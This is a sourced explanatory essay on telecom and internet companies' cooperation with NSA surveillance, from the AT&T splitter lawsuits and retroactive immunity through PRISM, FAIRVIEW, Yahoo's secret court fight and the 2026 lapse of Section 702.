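EFF sent the material to the Justice Department before filing it. Officials had it for at least four days and did not object to EFF filing it under seal. Klein's lawyers used this to argue that the government had never treated his knowledge as classified. AT&T asked Judge Vaughn Walker to make EFF return the documents as confidential company property, which amounted to admitting that they were genuine. Walker let EFF keep them but left them under seal. Wired News still published Klein's account and some of the pages in May 2006.

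The New York Times story also led at least one carrier to tell the NSA that it no longer wanted to hand over telephone records on presidential authority alone and would prefer a court order. The government obtained one from the FISA Court on May 24, 2006. The NSA's general counsel said the company had driven the change. A carrier therefore had enough bargaining power to get a judge involved, at least once the programme was public.

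AT&T argued that the customers could not show they had been harmed and that the law protected the company from being sued. The government joined the case in May and invoked the state secrets privilege. Precedent favoured the government. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Hepting v. AT&T Corporation* (2006) recounts how an appeals court had upheld the privilege in a suit over SHAMROCK, the telegram programme, even though Congress had already made much about it public. The appeals court thought that confirming whether the NSA had intercepted a particular person's messages would still help a foreign analyst.

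Walker read the government's classified evidence and, on July 20, 2006, refused to dismiss the case. He reasoned that the government's and AT&T's own public statements had made the existence of some cooperation no real secret, and he did not treat Klein's evidence or press reports as proof of what was public. Dismissing the case at the start, he wrote, "would sacrifice liberty for no apparent enhancement of security" (quoted in JURIST's *Judge rejects DOJ bid to dismiss NSA wiretapping suit against telecom giant*, 2006). *Court Denies State Secrets Claim in Wiretapping Case* (Aftergood, 2006) called the ruling a rare defeat for the state secrets privilege. Walker was more cautious about call records, because the government had neither confirmed nor denied collecting them.

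The ruling allowed the case to continue but did not find that AT&T had done anything illegal. Walker also allowed an immediate appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hepting v. AT&T*. Congress changed the law before the appeals court ruled.

### The argument over retroactive immunity

Retroactive immunity is a law that ends lawsuits against companies for help they have already given. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence argued for it in *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2007* (2007). The committee had seen the government's letters to the companies and concluded that the companies had acted in good faith, because the government had asked for help during a national emergency and had told them in writing that the request was lawful. The committee also worried that companies would hesitate to help in future if they could be sued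 for trusting the government. The companies complained that the state secrets privilege prevented them from showing a court the letters that might clear them.

Critics replied that the law already protected companies that acted properly. Under the criminal wiretap statute, a carrier could rely on a written certification that no warrant was required, that the request met all statutory requirements and that the government needed the help. If AT&T had received one, it did not need a new law. The NSA Office of the Inspector General first records a certification in those words on January 24, 2006, more than four years after the programme began and five weeks after the New York Times story. The earlier letters cited the President's constitutional powers instead. Companies as large as AT&T also had experienced lawyers, and several other firms had hesitated over or refused similar requests.

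Senator Russ Feingold also objected, in the Congressional Record's *FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (2008), that more than 70 senators still knew almost nothing about the programme whose participants the bill would protect. He called the bill "a capitulation".

The claim of good faith is most persuasive for the first weeks after September 11, when further attacks seemed likely and nobody knew how long the programme would last. It is weaker for the later renewals, because by 2004 the companies had had years to ask for a court order, and the events of 2006 suggest they could have obtained one for at least some of the data. But the companies could not have known how poor the secret legal advice was, and the officials who had hidden it were better placed to prevent the mistake.

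The Senate voted 66 to 32 against removing immunity from the bill, and Bush signed the FISA Amendments Act on July 10, 2008. The law let the Attorney General end a suit by certifying to the judge that the company had acted under a court order or one of the older certifications, had helped with a presidential counterterrorism programme after receiving a written request that described the activity as authorised by the President and lawful, or had not helped at all.

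Both sides could submit documents and arguments. The judge then had to dismiss the suit if "substantial evidence" supported the certification, as the Congressional Research Service's *Retroactive Immunity Provided by the FISA Amendments Act of 2008* explains. For the presidential programme, the judge needed to decide only whether the company had received a letter that called the activity lawful, not whether it was lawful. The law did not specify which official had to have judged the activity lawful, so even the letters of March 2004 could qualify.

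Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed his certification that September. He publicly denied that the government had run a dragnet of message content, but he kept secret which category applied to which company. Walker dismissed *Hepting* and dozens of related cases on June 3, 2009. An appeals court upheld the immunity law in December 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision in October 2012. A company could qualify for immunity whether or not it had helped, so the dismissals did not reveal what any of them had done.

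### Qwest's refusal and Joseph Nacchio

In May 2006, USA Today reported that Qwest, a Denver telephone company, had refused to give the NSA its customers' call records. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, the company's former chief executive, said the government had approached Qwest in the autumn of 2001. The lawyer said Nacchio had asked whether there was a warrant and refused when he learned there was none.

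Nacchio was then facing trial for insider trading. A jury convicted him in April 2007 of selling stock in early 2001 when he knew Qwest was likely to miss its financial targets. In court papers released that October, he claimed he had met NSA officials on February 27, 2001, and declined a request he thought was illegal. He said the agency had punished Qwest by withholding a valuable contract. He wanted to tell the jury that he had expected Qwest to win secret government work and so had reason to be optimistic.

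No court accepted the claim of retaliation, and the jury never heard most of the classified evidence. The released papers were partly redacted, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what the NSA had asked for. The meeting took place more than six months before September 11, so the request cannot have been part of STELLARWIND. Nacchio also had an interest in presenting himself as a victim of the government. None of this proves he was lying, and an agency that wanted to punish a company could choose another contractor without recording why.

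According to the inspector general's draft, the NSA asked Company E in early 2002 for call records to help protect the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, where Qwest was the local telephone company. Company E's chief executive agreed on February 11, and the company sent a written proposal eight days later. Talks continued into 2003, until the company's general counsel decided against helping. The draft does not identify Company E. If it was Qwest, Nacchio, who ran the company until June 2002, had agreed to at least one request, and the final refusal came after he left.

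Qwest's refusal would have only partly protected its customers. AT&T had routed its links with other networks, including Qwest, through the splitters in San Francisco, so messages passing between AT&T and Qwest there could be copied even though Qwest had refused.

### What the courts could not decide

The immunity law protected the companies but not the government, so in September 2008 EFF's clients sued the NSA and other defendants in *Jewel v. NSA*. They claimed the surveillance violated the Constitution, FISA and other laws, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation*. Walker dismissed the case in 2010, but an appeals court revived it the following year. In February 2015 a new judge, Jeffrey White, ruled for the government on the claim that copying internet traffic violated the Fourth Amendment.

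To have standing to sue, the customers needed to show that the surveillance had affected them personally. They asked Brian Reid, a networking expert, to review the evidence. Reid (2018) considered it "very likely" that their messages had passed through the Folsom Street building at least once in 17 years and that the splitters had copied them. Snowden submitted a sworn statement with a copy of the inspector general's draft. The customers also had a letter that the NSA had declassified in 2015, after the New York Times sued for records. It named AT&T, Verizon, Verizon Wireless and Sprint as companies covered by the later court-ordered programme for collecting telephone records.

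White nevertheless ruled for the government in April 2019. He found that the evidence he could use did not establish the customers' standing, and that continuing the case would endanger state secrets. He put part of his reasoning in a classified order that the customers could not read. The appeals court agreed in 2021 that they had too little evidence, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2022.

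Other plaintiffs won at first but lost on appeal. A judge in Detroit ruled in 2006 that the wiretapping programme was unconstitutional, but an appeals court overturned the decision because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had monitored them. In another case, the government had accidentally given lawyers for Al-Haramain, an Islamic charity, a classified document that apparently showed surveillance of them, but an appeals court stopped them from using it. Walker relied only on public evidence when he ruled in 2010 that the government had wiretapped them illegally. He awarded damages, but the appeals court reversed him in 2012 because Congress had not allowed such suits against the government.

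The lawsuits made public a sworn technical account of the splitters, parts of AT&T's wiring plans and the opinions of experts who had studied them. They did not produce a lasting ruling on whether STELLARWIND was legal. They also did not force AT&T to reveal what letters it had received, or the NSA to explain what the machines in Room 641A did with the copied traffic.

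## What leaked documents showed about PRISM and the paid telecom partners

Some of what the lawsuits failed to reveal came from NSA files that Edward Snowden gave to journalists, which newspapers began publishing in June 2013. The files included briefing slides, budget papers and user guides. These are good evidence of what officials told each other but less reliable on technical detail, because the writers were often simplifying for people who already knew the background.

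Most of what outsiders know about PRISM, the programme for obtaining messages from internet companies, comes from a 41-slide presentation of April 2013. Snowden asked the Washington Post to publish all of it, but the paper refused. The first four slides came out on June 6. According to Electrospaces' *What is known about NSA's PRISM program* (2014), a slide-by-slide reconstruction, journalists have published 19 slides in total, four more have appeared on television, some only in part, and the other 18 are still secret.

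### Nine companies and $20 million a year

One slide lists when collection from each of nine providers began: Microsoft in September 2007, Yahoo in March 2008, Google in January 2009, Facebook in June 2009, PalTalk in December 2009, YouTube in September 2010, Skype in February 2011, AOL in March 2011 and Apple in October 2012.

A caption in The Washington Post's *NSA slides explain the PRISM data-collection program* (2013) described these as the dates when each company "joined the program", which wrongly suggests that they volunteered. The companies were under legal orders, and Yahoo fought its order in court. The slide gives Yahoo's start date as March 12, 2008, but a document that the government declassified in 2014 shows that Yahoo began the surveillance on May 12, and the slide does not explain the difference. Apple's late start is just as hard to interpret. The Washington Post's first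 article on PRISM, *Documents*, took it as proof that "resistance is possible", but admitted that its reporters did not know the reasons for the delay.

The companies supplied emails, chats, videos, voice messages, photos and stored files, though the details varied by provider. According to a separate guide to Skype, the NSA could get the audio of calls to ordinary telephones, as well as video, chat and file transfers between computers. Yahoo, Google and Microsoft accounted for 98 percent of PRISM's output, and the presenter's notes included the line "we need to make sure we don't harm these sources".

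After the Guardian revealed that the NSA reimbursed companies for their expenses, Electrospaces concluded that the $20 million a year on one PRISM slide was more likely the total the NSA paid them. Reporters had first taken it to be the cost of the whole programme. If Electrospaces is right, companies that were compelled to cooperate also received money, although reimbursing their costs is different from paying them to cooperate.

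The number of targets is harder to establish. A chart shows about 45,000 selectors, such as email addresses, under surveillance by September 2012. A screenshot from April 5, 2013, shows 117,675 "current entries", which The Washington Post described as active surveillance targets. But the government later estimated 89,138 targets in 2013 for all surveillance under Section 702, which included PRISM. The 117,675 entries were therefore probably database records rather than people or groups. None of these figures includes the people, some of them Americans, who exchanged messages with the targets.

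### "Directly from the servers"

The presentation's most disputed claim was that PRISM collected data "directly from the servers" of the companies. The Post and the Guardian took this to mean that the NSA itself could access the servers. Several companies denied having agreed to "direct access", and Google said it had no "back door" for the government.

The slide compared two kinds of collection: PRISM, which obtained messages from the companies' servers, and upstream collection, which intercepted them as they passed along cables. "Directly from the servers" therefore described where the messages came from, not who fetched them. The Guardian published the slide on June 8 to make the distinction clear. Electrospaces argues that the Post had also misread a passage about equipment on companies' premises. The passage came from the NSA inspector general's draft report on STELLARWIND, a programme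 that ended before PRISM began.

The newspapers' account changed as more slides came out. On June 29 the Post published four slides showing that supervisors reviewed each request and the FBI collected the data. In October the French newspaper Le Monde published another, which said that the NSA had no direct relationship with the providers under PRISM. Glenn Greenwald, who had led the Guardian's coverage, kept the claim of direct access in his 2014 book. He explained that he meant the agency could tell companies what it wanted and get it, not that it had "full, unlimited access".

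The companies' denials were accurate but incomplete. A company can truthfully deny giving the NSA direct access while handing the same messages to the FBI under a secret order. But the newspapers' error mattered, because a company that receives requests can at least count them and challenge them in court, which the companies could not have done if the NSA had been able to search the servers itself.

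It remains unclear how the companies handed over data and whether PRISM allowed real-time surveillance. Techdirt's *Newly Leaked NSA Slides On PRISM Add To Confusion* (2013) noted that people were drawing opposite conclusions from the same slides. Computer Weekly's *The Washington Post reveals more details of NSA Prism programme* reported that, according to the Post's annotations, the FBI used government equipment at the companies. But Google said it sent the data itself, by secure transfer or in person. The Post also said its reporting had confirmed that PRISM allowed real-time surveillance. Electrospaces doubts this, because the "notifications" listed on one slide may have been ordinary messages that a service sends when someone logs in.

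### How a PRISM request travelled

The slides and later official accounts agree on the main steps:

1. An NSA analyst enters a selector into a targeting system. It can be an email address but not a keyword. The analyst asks for future messages, stored messages or both.
2. A reviewer at the NSA checks that the analyst has a "reasonable belief" that the target is a foreigner outside the United States. The Post explained this as 51 percent confidence. A second NSA office then gives final approval.
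3. If the request is for stored messages, the FBI checks its own database to filter out known Americans.
4. The FBI sends the selector to a provider that has already received a directive, and the provider must hand over messages to or from that selector.
5. The FBI passes the data to the NSA, which sorts it into separate databases for voice, written content and metadata. The CIA and the FBI each receive a portion.
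6. Collection continues until the government withdraws the selector. Just Security explains that the government then asks the provider to stop and also blocks further data at its own end.

Electrospaces cites these reviews as evidence against Snowden's claim that analysts could read almost anyone's communications without restriction. The Hindu's *Washington Post releases four new Prism slides* stressed instead that the NSA's own supervisors were the only check on an analyst's judgement about the target's identity and location. The reviews did happen, but most of the reviewers worked for the agency that wanted the messages, and no judge approved individual selectors. The provider saw the selectors, but a list of account names would have given it little reason to object to any of them.

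### Upstream collection from cables

Upstream collection also relied on Section 702, but it involved the companies that run the internet's main cables and switches. The NSA gave these companies selectors too. AT&T, for example, filtered traffic as the agency instructed and forwarded the results, as ProPublica describes.

| | PRISM | Upstream |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | Internet companies' servers | Cables and switches |
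| Agency dealing with the company | FBI | NSA |
| Messages from before the request | Yes | No |
| Messages that only mention a selector | No | Yes |
| Share of internet communications acquired under Section 702, 2011 | About 91% | About 9% |
| Usual storage period | Five years | Two years |

The 9 percent figure is a poor measure of how intrusive upstream collection was, because it counts only the messages the NSA acquired, not the much larger flow that the equipment scanned to find them. PRISM, by contrast, began with a known account, so the provider did not need to search everyone else's messages.

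One slide, shown in a Brazilian television report, gives an example of how Americans' messages could enter the system. An analyst targets the address "badguy@yahoo.com", and its owner sends an email that passes through the United States. The equipment detects the address but cannot determine whether the recipient is American. The slide labels this "Collection allowed", because only the target has to be foreign.

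### AT&T and the FAIRVIEW papers

The equipment in that example belonged to FAIRVIEW, a partnership with one telecom company that began in 1985. The New York Times and ProPublica studied the leaked FAIRVIEW documents and reported in August 2015 that the company was AT&T, although the company's name does not appear in them.

ProPublica's *A Trail of Evidence Leading to AT&T's Partnership with the NSA* describes how reporters identified AT&T as the company behind FAIRVIEW. Jeff Larson, one of the reporters, told PBS that they had searched the papers for acronyms AT&T used internally and gone through Federal Communications Commission records. New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) summarised other matches. A FAIRVIEW cable was repaired on the same date as a cable AT&T operated, and AT&T provided the United Nations internet line that was monitored under FAIRVIEW. Several former intelligence officials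 confirmed the identification. Any one of these clues might have been a coincidence, but together they make a strong case.

The leaked documents suggest that AT&T had an unusually close relationship with the NSA. According to the passages that Common Dreams (2015) quotes, AT&T had installed surveillance equipment in at least 17 of its US internet hubs, far more than Verizon had, and its engineers were the first to try out new NSA technology. The number of hubs fits J. Scott Marcus's earlier estimate of 15 to 20 sites, but it does not confirm his view of how much domestic traffic those sites covered.

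The NSA spent $188.9 million on FAIRVIEW, twice what it spent on STORMBREW, its next-largest corporate partnership, according to KQED. That is more than nine times the annual cost given on the PRISM slide. The figure is the programme's budget and doesn't show how much AT&T received.

Scientific American reported that NSA staff praised AT&T's "extreme willingness to help" and called the relationship "highly collaborative". Another document contains a reminder to staff that "this is a partnership, not a contractual relationship", quoted in BetaNews' *New Snowden documents show AT&T helped the NSA spy on internet traffic*. This is strong evidence that the agency valued AT&T and wanted to stay on good terms with it. But the officials who ran the partnership had reason to describe it as a success, and their documents don't record what AT&T's executives thought.

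### Taking data without the companies' knowledge

The NSA was also taking data from Google and Yahoo without asking them. *NSA Infiltrates Links to Yahoo, Google Data Centers Worldwide, Snowden Documents Say* (Gellman and Soltani, 2013) revealed MUSCULAR, a project the agency ran with its British counterpart, GCHQ. Both companies copied users' data between data centres in different countries over private fibre-optic links. The two agencies tapped those links and copied everything that passed along them, and the NSA kept part of it.

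An NSA slide titled "Google Cloud Exploitation" included a sketch of where the public internet met Google's internal network. Two engineers with close ties to Google cursed when reporters showed it to them. Google's chief legal officer said the company was "outraged", according to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Secretly Breaking Into Google, Yahoo Data Links* (2013).

MUSCULAR operated outside the United States, so the FISA Court did not oversee it, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Google 'outraged' by NSA targeting of international data centers* pointed out. According to one weekly report, the British operators let the NSA use 100,000 selectors, more than twice the number in PRISM. The reporters doubted that even 100,000 selectors could explain the millions of records NSA headquarters reportedly received each day.

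The project shows that a company's presence in an agency's files does not prove that it cooperated. Google gave the NSA some data under legal orders, while the agency took other data without its knowledge. The published reports do not give the locations where the agencies tapped the links, so a cable operator may have helped them even though Google and Yahoo did not.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

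A later leak came from inside Microsoft. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the NSA, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Their reporting was based on internal Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence.

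In late 2021 Yossi Sariel, the commander of Israel's Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. The unit told Microsoft it wanted to move up to 70 percent of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. Nadella called the partnership "critical", and Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit to build a separate area in the cloud. Microsoft expected the work to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. By July 2025, the documents suggest, its servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The documents do not show how much of this belonged to Unit 8200.

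The claims about how the unit used the recordings come from interviews. Three Israeli intelligence sources said officers had used them to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the system had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives.

The evidence about what Microsoft knew is mixed. Records of the 2021 meeting do not mention Palestinians and apparently do not state the project's purpose. One intelligence source said managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had heard that the files were audio and that the unit had run out of space. The source added, "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out." Microsoft replied that Nadella had attended for only ten minutes, that the work concerned cybersecurity and that the company had never known of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

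Microsoft had already done one review that year and said it had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* says the review found none partly because the employees who knew the most stayed silent. After the August article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review and noted that its standard terms prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians (Microsoft, 2025).

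On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. This contradicted the Israeli military's denial. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy promises to customers.

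The surveillance may have continued after the cut-off. The military had hurriedly moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of the Dutch data centre after the article appeared, possibly to Amazon's cloud, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate Microsoft (O'Carroll 2025: *Irish authorities asked to investigate Microsoft over alleged unlawful data processing*).

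Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in May 2026, and Microsoft placed the subsidiary under Microsoft France, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Daily Sabah reported that investigators had looked into whether Israeli employees had fully informed headquarters about the military's use of Azure. If they had not, Microsoft's leaders could have been truthful about what they knew while managers in Israel knew more.

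Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The company promised stricter checks before signing national-security contracts, a review of how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries, and an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns. The Decoder noted that the summary did not mention the departures in Israel. A month earlier, EFF had complained that Microsoft still had not said exactly which services it had suspended. Neither the company nor its lawyers opened the stored files, so the evidence that the files contained Palestinians' phone calls still comes from the journalists' sources.

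## What court rulings and official reviews showed about compelled companies

Yahoo, one of the nine companies on the leaked PRISM slide, had fought in a secret court in 2007 and 2008 to avoid helping with this kind of surveillance. It lost, and the public did not learn which company had brought the case until 2013. The government then released redacted case files in stages. Together with later court rulings and reports by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (the Privacy Board), the files show how much a company can do when the law compels it to help, and how closely anyone watches what the agencies do with the data.

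### Yahoo's secret case

In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary law. It let the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence approve warrantless surveillance of people abroad for up to a year at a time and direct companies to help. Yahoo refused, and on November 21 the government asked the FISA Court to compel it to comply.

Yahoo argued that the surveillance violated the Fourth Amendment because no judge had issued a warrant. It relied on the rights of Americans, who might be targeted while overseas or exchange messages with foreign targets. It also argued that the Act left judges too little power, because they could reject some of the government's procedures only for clear error. After the Act expired on February 16, 2008, Yahoo also argued that the court could no longer enforce directives issued under it.

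The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected all these arguments on April 25, 2008, in its opinion *In re Directives to Yahoo!, Inc. Pursuant to Section 105B*. But the judge also criticised the government for having "inexplicably modified and added to" the certifications and procedures behind the directives without properly informing the court. Yahoo could not have noticed the changes, because the government had filed those papers for the judge alone.

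The government wanted the surveillance to start at once. ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014), written by Yahoo's lawyers, recounts that they could read the ruling on April 29 but could not take notes. They received a copy on May 5, and the government demanded an answer the same day. When Yahoo tried to appeal before complying, the government asked the court to fine it at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week until it complied. The lawyers calculated that this would have cost more than $25 million in the first month and more than $400 million in the second. In a declaration that Yahoo could not see, the Director of National Intelligence told the court that a delay "could cause great harm to the United States". The court refused to wait for the appeal, and Yahoo began complying that May.

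The appeal went to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which had decided only one case before. It ruled against Yahoo on August 22, 2008. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review's *In re Directives Pursuant to Section 105B* deals with three main questions:

1. Could Yahoo rely on its customers' rights? The government said no, but the judges held that it could, because the Act let a company challenge a directive without limiting the grounds.
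2. Did the government need warrants? The judges compared the surveillance to drug tests of high-school athletes, which the Supreme Court had allowed without warrants because their purpose went beyond ordinary law enforcement. They held that a similar exception covered surveillance of foreign powers and their agents abroad, partly because getting warrants would take time.
3. Was the surveillance reasonable even without warrants? The judges weighed national security against the safeguards for Americans, which included limits on keeping their information and a finding by the Attorney General that the target was probably a foreign power or its agent. They found the safeguards sufficient and noted that Yahoo had "presented no evidence of any actual harm".

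Yahoo had little chance of finding such evidence. The government had given the judges a classified appendix longer than the file it shared with Yahoo. The appendix included an earlier FISA Court decision on the procedures in dispute, and Yahoo's lawyers did not see that decision until August 2014. They also could not test the government's assurance that it kept no database of messages collected incidentally from Americans who were not targets. The assurance may have been literally true, because agencies using Section 702 stored such messages alongside those of the targets instead of in a separate database. The FBI searched the stored data for information about Americans.

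The ruling on the first question still mattered because, as ZwillGen points out, the government argued in later cases that only companies, not their customers, could challenge this surveillance. If the government had won on both questions, nobody could have challenged the surveillance until prosecutors used the results in a criminal trial.

After Yahoo lost, the judges let the government show documents from the case to other technology firms to persuade them to hand over data, according to the ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. Yahoo could not give those firms its own account of the case.

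### What a company can do under a gag order

The Court of Review published a version of its opinion in January 2009 without Yahoo's name. An accompanying order barred the company and its lawyers from revealing that name or anything else classified, under threat of criminal penalties and contempt of court. The lawyers had originally been told to expect 25 years of silence. Yahoo's customers therefore could not know that it had resisted, and when the PRISM slides came out in June 2013, Yahoo looked no different from a company that had agreed at once.

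On June 14, eight days after the first slides appeared, Yahoo asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review to publish more of the case. By the end of the month, the government had agreed that the company's name was no longer secret. On September 11, 2014, the court unsealed the declassified parts of the appeal file in its order *In re Directives Pursuant to Section 105B* (2014), and Yahoo released more than 1,500 pages. Yahoo released files from the lower court in May 2016, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*.

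A company in this position can still hire lawyers with security clearances, challenge the directive and appeal. It can also refuse and make the government go to court, as Yahoo did. Since 2015 it has been allowed to publish the number of national-security orders it receives, but only in broad ranges and after a delay. It cannot tell the customer about the order, describe it to the press or discuss it with another company.

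A company can also decide in advance what data to hold. If a service encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, the company has no readable copy to hand over. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* describes a criminal subpoena that the messaging service Signal received in October 2026. Signal could supply only the dates when the user created the account and when it last connected. A company that needs to read its customers' data to provide its service doesn't have this option.

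### How Section 702 compelled companies

Congress replaced the expired Protect America Act in July 2008 with Section 702. It was part of the same law that gave the telephone companies immunity for past help, but it also told companies what would happen if they helped in future. The process worked as follows:

1. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence wrote a certification each year. It set out how agencies would choose targets and limit their use of Americans' information. From 2018 it also had to include rules for searching the data.
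2. The FISA Court checked the procedures against the law and the Fourth Amendment. It could approve them for up to a year or order the government to fix them.
3. The government sent directives to companies and could then add targets without returning to the court.
4. The companies had to help secretly. The government paid them for their assistance, and nobody could successfully sue them for obeying a directive.
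5. A company could ask the court to cancel or change the directive. If it simply refused, it risked a contempt ruling, as Yahoo had.

The law set no standard fine. The government had proposed the $250,000 a day for Yahoo, and a judge would have had to decide the amount.

This was much better than the letters that the telephone companies had received after September 11, because a company now knew which law applied and could go to a court. But legal protection also made it easier to comply without asking questions. A company could expect payment if it obeyed, and legal bills and possibly fines if it fought.

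### What the reviewers found

The government estimated that the surveillance had 349,823 targets in 2025, nearly four times as many as in 2013. There is no official count of how many Americans had their messages collected because they were in touch with a target.

In its first major report on Section 702, published in July 2014, the Privacy Board found that the core of the programme was lawful and valuable, and saw no evidence of deliberate abuse. In about 30 of the counterterrorism cases it examined, Section 702 had provided the first lead to an unknown suspect or plot. Members were more worried about searches for Americans and about upstream collection of messages that merely mentioned a target. The FBI did not count its searches for Americans at the time, so the board could not know how many there were. Members agreed unanimously on ten recommendations.

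The board had those numbers by its next report, in September 2023. The FBI ran 3.4 million searches for Americans in 2021, a figure officials later revised to 2.97 million, according to Reason's *Government Watchdog Calls Out Dangers in Section 702 Surveillance* (2023). Almost two million of them were searches for possible victims in one investigation into foreign hacking. But the board also found that improper searches related to civil unrest "numbered in the tens of thousands" between November 2020 and December 2021, as quoted in the Brennan Center's *Civil Liberties Advocates' Statement on PCLOB Section 702 Report* (2023).

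All five members still wanted Congress to renew Section 702 and to strengthen oversight, Lawfare reported. They split three to two over whether a judge should approve access to the results of searches for Americans. The majority made 19 recommendations. The two Republican members said the majority had "not focused on the actual risks at hand", according to The Record.

The FISA Court had been finding violations for years. In October 2011 Judge John Bates ruled that parts of upstream collection were unconstitutional because the NSA was acquiring up to 56,000 purely domestic messages a year. He complained that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection programme for the third time in less than three years. In 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that only mentioned a target, after admitting that its analysts had repeatedly broken the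 rules on searching for Americans. A 2022 opinion described FBI searches for 133 people arrested during protests over the police killing of George Floyd and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

These violations happened after the companies had handed over the data. A company could check that a directive was valid and hand over data only from the accounts it listed, but it would not know whether an FBI agent later looked up a protester, so its right to go to court was little help against such misuse.

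### Is the supervision good enough?

Supporters of Section 702 can point out that most of these failures are public because the system found them. The court forced the agencies to change their procedures, and the board could read classified files. Congress also responded. In 2015 it provided for outside lawyers to argue before the FISA Court in important cases, and in 2024 it made 56 changes to Section 702. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told CyberScoop that the 2024 changes "had a dramatic effect". The main evidence is the fall in FBI searches for Americans. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026) gives 119,383 searches for 2022, about twice the 2023 total and 16 times the 2025 total.

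The reported number of searches may be too low. In 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that an FBI system had a filter that let staff pick out the people in contact with a target and read their messages. The FBI did not log these uses as searches. Department officials noticed the problem in about August 2024. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, an advocacy group that favours a warrant requirement, says the uses clearly met the legal definition of a search. Gerstell replies that most would probably have complied with the rules anyway, but acknowledges that nobody has the data to be sure. Most of the decline in searches came before 2024, before officials noticed the problem, so the decline is probably real, but its size in the last two years is uncertain.

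The filter also shows the main weakness of the oversight, which is that the court and the board depend heavily on agencies to record what they do and report their own mistakes. Judge Bates learned of the domestic messages because the government told him, about three years after the court had first approved the collection. This oversight can correct an agency that reports honestly, even if late, but it is much less likely to catch one that miscounts or hides its mistakes.

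Measuring the benefits is just as difficult. The government has said that more than 60 percent of the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary, relies on information from Section 702. That is good evidence that officials depend on the programme, but it doesn't show how much they could have learned through individual court orders. In 2026 officials also credited the programme with stopping an attack on a Taylor Swift concert in 2024. George Barnes, a former deputy director of the NSA, told CyberScoop that he understood the need to release such examples but was frustrated because they showed adversaries what the agency could do.

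### The company that won

At least one company has successfully challenged a directive in court. In 2022 the FISA Court ruled that an unnamed firm did not have to help because it was not an "electronic communication service provider", the kind of business Section 702 covered. The Court of Review agreed in 2023 and said that Congress would have to change the definition if it was out of date.

In April 2024, Congress changed the definition to cover any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or could do so. Critics warned that landlords and coffee shops might have to help the NSA. The law made exceptions for homes, hotels and restaurants, among others, but still covered a very wide range of businesses. According to press reports, the real target was data centres, the buildings full of servers that other companies rent, but the government has never confirmed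 this.

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, later tried to narrow the definition, but his language did not become law. The Biden administration promised to use the new power only for the type of business that had prompted it. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CyberScoop that the Trump administration had made no such promise. Goitein said there was no reliable information about whether the government had used the wider definition.

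The case is the best evidence that the secret courts do not approve everything the government wants. The company won on a narrow reading of the statute, which is a more promising argument than the constitutional one that Yahoo lost. But the victory lasted only about two years. The public also had to debate the new definition without knowing its purpose, so much of the debate was about whether it covered businesses such as coffee shops.

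### The lapse of Section 702

The 2024 law was due to expire in April 2026. By then the Privacy Board had only one member, Beth Williams, a Republican. Its staff published a report that month under rules for working without a quorum. Nextgov reported that the staff praised Section 702 and warned that the FBI might now be making too few searches for information about Americans and missing threats. Laperruque called it "a BethCLOB report", a play on the board's initials, PCLOB. The low search numbers might reflect excessive caution, but a staff report overseen by one member deserves less weight than the five-member reviews of 2014 and 2023.

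Congress passed short extensions of Section 702 while it argued over renewal. Democratic support collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to temporarily lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). On June 11 the House failed to pass another extension (ABC News, 2026, *House fails to pass short-term extension of FISA*). Section 702 lapsed the next day under a clause that repealed it automatically.

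Collection can continue until March 17, 2027, under the certification that the FISA Court approved in March 2026. Some commentators argued that companies might now refuse to obey directives, or hesitate for fear of losing their protection from lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service found little in the law to support a refusal. Existing directives remain in force until they expire, the protection from lawsuits still applies to them, and the court can still punish a company that disobeys.

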